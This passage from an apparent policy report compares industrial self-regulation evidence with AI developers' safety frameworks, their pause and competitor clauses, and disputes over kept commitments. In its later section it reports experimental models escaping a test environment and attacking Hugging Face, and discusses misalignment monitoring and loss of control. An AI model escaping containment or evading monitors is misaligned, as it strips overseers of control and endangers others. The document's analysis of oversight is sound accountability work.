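The same two economists got a much better result when they studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used records from 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 to estimate that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, shows that members of Responsible Care had more accidents than non-members. Each year there were 1.59 accidents per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 others, counting only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The 69 percent reduction is relative to an estimate of what would have happened if the members had not joined. To make that estimate, the researchers used the share of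 a firm's pollution that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The government was already forcing firms to reduce these pollutants, so firms with a high share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The equipment that removes the pollutants does little to prevent falls or explosions, so a high share should affect accidents only by making firms more likely to join.

The evidence that the programme reduced accidents is more convincing than the estimate of how many it prevented. The model implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year outside the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. For accidents that involved process failures or breaches related to the codes, it implies 6.70. The two figures can't both be right, because every accident in that narrower group also counts towards the total. The results are significant only at the 10 percent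 level, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When they instead matched each member plant with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Even that smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year in property damage.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between accidents and pollution by what each costs the firm. A company that prevents an explosion saves its own equipment and pays less for insurance and legal claims. It can often do this cheaply by getting managers to watch for mistakes and correct them. Its workers will help because an explosion could hurt them. To cut pollution, a company usually has to redesign a process or buy treatment equipment, and it may get nothing back if the chemical is unregulated.

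Responsible Care had no outside inspector for accidents either, but it gave managers several reasons to notice them. Plants audited their own safety, chief executives signed annual reports, and executives from leading firms put pressure on laggards at quarterly regional meetings. These weak tools may be enough when a company has neglected a change that would benefit it anyway.

On this explanation, an AI developer's framework should work best against harm that the developer would suffer. A company loses money if someone steals its model, or if the model deletes a large customer's files. It loses much less if a stranger uses the model to defraud pensioners. Catastrophes are harder to classify. A developer whose model helped cause a pandemic would probably not survive, but its losses would be tiny compared with everyone else's. Managers may also discount a disaster they have never seen.

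A company could also cite real progress on the risks it bears itself as evidence that its framework works in general. Chemical firms could have truthfully cited their improved accident figures in this way even if the air quality for their neighbours had not changed.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to get an outside audit. Under the original rules, a factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

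The system had many of the protections that people propose for AI audits. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

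Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They left about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under the old rules. For the other half, chosen at random, they picked each plant's auditor by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges then re-measured a random fifth of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

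In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, they sent engineers to some of the plants that still used it. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), but the engineers found that 59 percent were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

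The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. Duflo and colleagues couldn't test each change separately, but reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

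Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator responded to violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. The worst polluters therefore had a strong reason to clean up once reports were honest, while moderate polluters had very little.

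The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that the extreme readings were real. Water pollution fell without a compensating rise in air pollution, which rules out one obvious kind of displacement. The volume of waste water stayed the same, so plants hadn't just diluted it. But the researchers didn't measure solid waste or pollution at other factories.

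They estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but warned that both figures rested on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to bribe the engineers who checked their work.

This is the best causal evidence in any of these fields, because a lottery decided which plants got the new system. It suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of a ban may not keep an AI assessor honest if the company can choose someone else next year. Frontier developers choose their own outside assessors, so the same conflict of interest can arise, although a nonprofit that wants to be known for its independence has more reason to resist it than a small audit firm competing on price. Pollution also fell under the new system, but a similar reduction in harm from AI would require a regulator that acts on honest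 reports.

### Codes and good works inside a company

Frameworks also depend on the staff who apply them, and a company might hope that a written statement of values will improve their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who all imagined they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was based on the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and saw a short version of the code.

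Each person then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations taken mostly from real dilemmas. In one, a developer could take company code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the ethics code chose the hard drive, compared with six of the 56 who hadn't. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in any situation, among students or professionals.

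The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually not have detected a change in the answers of one person in ten. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, so the test measured only what the code added to that message. Participants said what they would do, without the pressure of a boss or deadline. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier research in other fields is mixed, and that several studies found people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

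A news story seemed to influence students more than the code of ethics did. One situation put to the students resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. The 19 students who mentioned the scandal all declined to write such software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. AI companies could test the idea cheaply by training some teams with detailed accounts of past failures and others with the policy alone.

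The finding about codes applies much more to broad principles, such as the five in OpenAI's policy agenda, than to a safety framework. A framework assigns tests and reports to named people, so it may affect their work even if nobody's values change.

Some researchers worry that visible good deeds could make conduct worse. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the way people feel freer to misbehave after doing something good. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people for a real job and told some of them about the employer's good works. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. In a 2017 working paper, List and Momeni reported that 20 percent more workers shirked their main duties when the company did good works. The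 published version, from 2021, covers more than 1,500 workers and reports a 24 percent increase.

But Burbano and Chiles ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. Workers lied to their employer substantially less when it engaged in good works, and the reduction was about as large as that from having workers sign an honour pledge. Both results could be correct, since one experiment measured shirking and the other measured false reports.

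We can infer little about frontier AI developers from either experiment. Gig workers barely know the company that pays them and may never work for it again, while an AI researcher may have joined a company because of its stated mission. An example of moral licensing at an AI company would be a team that passes a demanding review of biological weapons risks and then becomes careless about fraud. That is possible, but the evidence is too inconsistent, and short online jobs are too different from work at an AI company, for us to judge whether it is likely.

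### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

The most favourable case for self-regulation is US nuclear power. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams inspect every plant and include experienced staff from other utilities, who can recognise problems that an outsider might miss. The institute grades each plant and lets the chief executives see how their own plants compare.

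Every utility had a strong interest in the others' safety, because another meltdown anywhere in the country might have turned the public and Congress against all reactors. US law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer takes the institute's grades into account, so a bad inspection can cost a utility money even without an accident.

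In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox compare his account with their own findings on Responsible Care. They point out that the institute involved fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety had less reason to fear a cheaper rival. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

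King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. In nuclear power, the commission could threaten penalties, while most of the detailed information came from the institute. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective industry programmes face outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care itself made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

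However, the evidence that the institute succeeded is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every US nuclear utility joined, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained years of experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost all firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. The effect of AI safety frameworks will also be hard to identify if every frontier developer adopts one because the law requires it.

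### Comparing these settings with frontier AI

| Setting | Number of firms | What outsiders can measure | Main penalty | Who pays the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | 130 to 160 members | Yearly toxic emissions and serious accidents | Expulsion, never used | No inspector |
| Gujarat, old system | Hundreds of plants | Pollution at the pipe or chimney | Closure or loss of power | The plant |
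| Gujarat, new system | Hundreds of plants | The same, with a fifth of readings checked | The same, plus lower pay for inaccurate auditors | A central fund |
| US nuclear power | A few dozen utilities | Shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses | Disclosure to a regulator that can close the plant | The industry, through membership fees |
| Frontier AI | About a dozen with published frameworks | Test results and some cases of misuse | Loss of reputation, and fines under newer laws | Mostly the developer, which uses its own staff |

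AI resembles nuclear power more than chemicals because it has so few companies. The leaders of a dozen developers can know each other, and staff from one company would understand another's work well enough to inspect it. But the companies compete directly and would be reluctant to show each other unreleased models. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties a trade association can use, and these rules could also restrict AI developers.

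AI developers only partly share the consequences of each other's accidents. Legislators might restrict all of them after a catastrophe, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. But after a smaller failure, such as a data leak, customers might just move to a competitor. After Bhopal, chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect, as nuclear utilities did, but this didn't make their voluntary programme effective against pollution. Shared exposure probably works better when combined with inspections, insurance and a regulator. Insurers could recreate one part of the nuclear system without new legislation by basing AI developers' premiums on an independent safety grade.

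The Gujarat reforms could apply fairly directly to tests of a model's abilities. A second assessor could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests within days, on the same version of the model, much as the engineers re-measured the factories' pollution. A public fund, financed by a levy on developers, could pay for the work. Randomly assigning assessors to developers would be harder, since few organisations can test frontier models and each would need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must work hard to get to know a client.

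Even a perfect rerun would only confirm what the developer measured. The government set the legal limit for soot as a number, but a capability threshold is often a description, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, that the developer wrote and interprets. An honest assessor could therefore agree with every score and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Researchers also couldn't easily look for suspicious scores just below a threshold, as they did in Gujarat, because a developer releases only a few major models a year.

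The pollution studies also concern harm that nobody wanted. Factories pollute as a by-product of making cloth or chemicals, so when one plant cleans up, it leaves no unmet demand for pollution that another could fill. But a criminal whom one AI company turns away still wants help and may seek it from another company. So even if a framework prevents misuse at the company that wrote it, we can't use these studies to estimate how much of that misuse moves elsewhere. They are a better guide to accidents during testing and internal deployment, which nobody wants either.

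## What the published frameworks commit companies to

Under Responsible Care, each chemical company chose its own targets and judged its own progress, so outsiders had few standards to hold it to. AI developers could avoid that weakness by making promises specific enough for outsiders to check. Two groups have read the developers' safety frameworks closely to see how far the promises in them can be checked.

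### Scoring the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. They based their 65 criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers published all 780 scores, each with the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

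All twelve companies scored poorly, from 8 percent for Cohere to 33 for OpenAI and 34 for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best provision any of them had written for each criterion would score 54 percent. The median company could therefore triple its score using only commitments that other developers have already made, but it would still fall far short of SaferAI's standard.

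These percentages measure the frameworks against a standard that the researchers call aspirational, since older industries took decades to reach it. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 percent. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because companies with weaker models can promise more when they don't expect to have to act on their promises.

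One criterion covers pause commitments. For full marks, a company must promise to stop development or deployment until it has the required safeguards, explain how it would stop before the risk became unacceptable, and describe how it would withdraw a model already in use. The possible marks are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent.

Amazon wrote that if a model reached a capability threshold, "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". Stelling and colleagues scored this commitment at 25 percent. It covers deployment but not development, and one passage mentions only public deployment, so Amazon might still be free to use the model internally.

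Anthropic scored 50 percent for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. It promised to pause training equally or more capable models until it had a stated level of protection against theft, and to withdraw a deployed model if nothing else worked. It lost marks because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that the policy didn't define, and because it set no explicit level of risk at which development had to stop.

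No company scored above 50 percent on pausing. OpenAI, Meta and xAI received the same score as Anthropic, though their promises differ a lot. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical threshold, while xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Those two promises don't seem to deserve equal scores. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks, but its count doesn't distinguish firm promises from hedged ones.

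The total score is also a poor guide to whether a company would pause. The pausing criterion makes up only 3.25 percent of the total, because it counts for 20 percent of a subheading that is itself 65 percent of one of four equally weighted headings. If Anthropic had deleted its pause commitment and dropped from 50 percent to zero on that criterion, its overall score would have fallen by only 1.6 points. The individual findings are more useful than the ranking for assessing harm.

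### What the companies leave to themselves

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. None of the twelve companies had stated a tolerance like this. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of deaths and the dollar amount of damage, but doesn't specify how likely such harm must be for it to hold a model back. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened" or "severe".

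The companies are equally vague about how well their safeguards must work. None sets a target, such as blocking 99 percent of attempts to get around a filter. Without one, a company can install a weak filter and still truthfully report that it has the required safeguard. OpenAI did write one fairly precise capability threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is reached when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

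Security against theft is a partial exception. The best score for describing security measures was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for measures against misuse. Amazon earned the 74 percent with nearly three pages of detail, down to the type of encryption. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams, unlike misuse teams, can borrow from established practice. The gap also fits Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation of why chemical firms cut accidents but not pollution, since theft, like an accident, hurts the company itself.

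Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing pauses and other costly steps. Some of this wording replaced firmer or more specific text. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, it replaced those dates with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of the three internal councils that might review its decisions with "appropriate governance function".

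Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, or might have learned that an earlier threshold was wrong. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its reasons at length when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, after their assessment closed.

California law may encourage developers to make vague commitments. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company is less likely to be fined if it writes in its framework that it "may" take a measure rather than that it "will".

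Few frameworks gave anyone outside management the power to object. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies didn't mention internal auditors. Nine scored 10 percent or less for having a board committee that oversees risk, although OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 percent. None of the twelve promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

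Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that staff had run the tests and filed the reports, but would not have to judge whether the filter worked. A comparable audit in Gujarat would have checked a factory's paperwork without measuring its smoke.

The frameworks are weakest on dangers that the companies haven't already listed. Nine of the twelve scored zero for looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI's trial framework of 2023 included a team to find new categories of risk, on the grounds that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the company later dropped this. Meta had the best process for adding risks discovered after release, but it applies only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so Meta might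 miss a model that helps with part of one. A company that watches only its listed categories may not notice when harm moves outside them.

Several companies list loss of control as a risk but offer little protection against it. The median score for measures to show that a model won't cause harm by itself was 6 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 30 percent. Anthropic promised to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the danger but gave no plan for gathering the evidence. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". That gives outsiders no way to judge whether the company will be ready in time, though it may be an honest answer, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model is safe.

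Stelling and colleagues suggest that a framework could help a company learn or let outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording makes sense for learning, because staff can't foresee which tests and safeguards will work, but it is a defect for accountability. They judge that the frameworks are better suited to learning, although California and the EU now rely on them for accountability.

### Grades for nine companies

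The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire that five companies returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their letter grades.

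The table sets some of these grades beside SaferAI's scores. Z.ai is the company formerly called Zhipu AI.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Framework grade, 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | D | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D- | F | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | F | F |
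| Z.ai | No framework | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | C- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F | F | F |

The two rankings of frameworks are similar, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and started from SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own reviewers still decided the grades.

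The "current harms" column is the closest either group comes to measuring results. The three companies with the best frameworks also have the best grades there, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, did better than Meta and xAI, which have one. We can't infer much about what frameworks achieve from nine companies that differ in size, products and national law. The grade also depends heavily on benchmarks and publicised incidents, and covers matters that most frameworks ignore, such as privacy and military work.

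No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety," which means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including for the danger of losing control of it. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and that their higher grades came from their research and support for outside researchers.

Most important for this question, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider it, depending partly on competitors. A reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, which is consistent with SaferAI's score of 10 percent on this point. The complaint about OpenAI was that it could adjust its requirements in response to competitors,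 but its 2025 text still required a halt at the Critical threshold. The reviewers also said that Meta had backslid, but the main report gave no details.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Supporters of a race to the top expected a leading company's caution to spread to other companies, and the reviewer's remark suggests that a retreat can spread the same way. But the institute doesn't show that any other company weakened its policy because Anthropic had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published their competitor provisions in 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite.

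### How much the grades depend on the graders

Both groups had to use judgement. At SaferAI, one of two researchers gave each initial score and two more checked it. Readers can look up the quotation and reasoning behind each score. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F.

Both also give companies credit for putting policies in writing. Stelling and colleagues gave marks for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. A careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI didn't test whether companies kept their commitments, though it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a promised report. The Future of Life Institute also considered companies' conduct,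 but it had to assume that official reports were true and couldn't assess spending on security.

Some graders want AI development to slow down. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher on the panel, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" and welcomed their moves towards a coordinated pause. Another panel member, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator is whether a company filled in the institute's questionnaire. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy. In its two-page summary, the institute openly states its aim of "creating reputational pressure".

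These views could easily affect a grade for "existential safety", where the experts disagree about what would be adequate. They matter much less for the changes in wording, which anyone can verify by comparing two versions of a policy.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

Four leading developers' frameworks take competitors' conduct into account, and the wording determines how far each developer can relax its safeguards. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

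OpenAI's clause is stricter because the company must stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. The clause was in the framework that OpenAI still applied to Astra in September 2026.

According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deploying a model, which version 2.0 didn't allow. Google DeepMind wrote that it would assess risk "holistically" but gave no method for doing so.

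Meta built the comparison with rivals into its threshold. In its 2025 framework, it promised to stop development if it couldn't reduce the risk from a model that "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a rival has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario, so the promise may not apply. Meta wouldn't need to lower any safeguard or announce a change. If Anthropic or OpenAI used their clauses about competitors as written, outsiders would at least hear about it.

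Anthropic has since replaced its clause with a requirement that its board and trust approve any case that relies heavily on marginal risk. This makes such a case harder to use but doesn't rule it out. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still objected that all the developers could relax their rules if their rivals were less strict.

An example shows how such clauses could lower everyone's standards. Suppose four companies each have a filter that blocks 90 percent of attempts at some serious misuse, and a determined attacker tries all four. If the results are independent, the attacker has a 34 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If one company then replaces its model with one whose filter blocks only 50 percent of attempts, that chance rises to 64 percent.

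The other three companies now have a reason to weaken their own filters. If they lower them to 60 percent one after another, the first adds 12 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, the second 8 and the third 5. Each company can truthfully claim to add less risk than the one before, and all three stay more protective than the rival that started it. Together they raise the attacker's chance from 64 to 89 percent. Even if that rival then repaired its filter completely, the attacker would still succeed 81 percent of the time, and each of the other three could point to two competitors with filters as weak as its own.

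Companies defend these clauses by arguing that a fixed standard may penalize careful developers without protecting anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues cite this argument and conclude that companies may need some way to coordinate.

The argument is sound if nearly everyone a company blocks gets the same help elsewhere. In the example, though, a strong filter stops 90 percent of attackers who give up after one refusal, and a weak one stops 60 percent, whatever competitors do. The case for relaxing a safeguard therefore depends on the share of blocked people who get the same help elsewhere. Neither Anthropic's 2025 clause nor OpenAI's conditions require the company to measure that share before lowering its safeguards. They also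 don't set a date for restoring the safeguards or require the company to restore them once the rival improves.

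## Whether companies kept their commitments

A framework can reduce harm only if the company acts on it. The first large check of whether AI companies keep their commitments covered those they began making to the White House in July 2023, which are older and looser than the safety frameworks.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and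 settled the rest with their colleagues.

The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

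Companies did best on their promise to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent. But half of them got full marks because they didn't make models that produce sound or images. Excluding this commitment, the overall average drops to about 47 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters from theft, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero.

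A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without telling anyone. Companies also have good reason to keep their defences against theft secret, since a detailed account would help thieves. Some companies on the list hardly develop models, so they had few parameters to protect.

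The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published about themselves, not on leaks or press reports. They gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

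A company could earn an accurate high score without its promise having changed anything. For example, every company passed the indicator on reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge what the companies would have done without that commitment.

The results cover 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI had not yet released a model that it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. More recent disputes concern promises that take effect only when a model becomes dangerous, which are harder to keep. The Midas Project has documented three of these disputes. It campaigns for stricter rules, so its accusations need to be read alongside the companies' replies and, where possible, company documents.

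### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule this out.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at this threshold needs safeguards "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. OpenAI had installed filters and account checks to stop criminals from misusing GPT-5.3-Codex. It also had software to guard against misalignment, which reviewed the model's activity inside the company after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the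 system card that this monitoring "does not protect against harm" well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and possibly California law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the safeguards are needed only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. The Safety Advisory Group had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions.

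The framework's text gives some support to both sides. A table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The risk column includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy where it describes a model that gets past OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column has no such condition, but its heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so OpenAI can argue that each safeguard applies only if the matching risk is present.

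*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the discussion site LessWrong before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cybersecurity capability alone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode saw no ambiguity, nor did Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, two commentators whom Gallagher cites. The critics' reading seems more natural, because a reader looking for the company's duties would check the column that lists them.

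Even on OpenAI's reading, its decision depended on the model's long-range autonomy, for which the company had no robust test. It relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. Other evidence in the system card was mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

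OpenAI assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked autonomy even though its tests for autonomy were weak. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, its own interpretation would probably have required the safeguards.

The dispute became more serious in July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a lawsuit against OpenAI that November, notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

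In February, OpenAI had described the same weakness, monitoring that works only after the fact. This doesn't prove the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack. The July models were different and were running in a research environment, and OpenAI might not consider a test large-scale internal deployment. Still, of the three disputes, this one comes closest to linking a contested promise to actual harm.

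### Google's update and xAI's honesty limit

Google DeepMind's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

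The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. If so, users had access to that model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

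The timing is only circumstantial evidence of that. But Google's first reply was inadequate even if Deep Think ran on the old model. The promise concerns what an update can do, and a rise from 31 to 85 percent on abstract puzzles looks like a material increase in performance. Google could answer that a better score on these puzzles doesn't make a model more useful to someone building a weapon. Its second reply was stronger, because a promise to evaluate a model isn't necessarily a promise to publish the results before launch. Google may have run every test it had promised. But outsiders still don't know which model users had, what the extra tests covered or when staff ran them.

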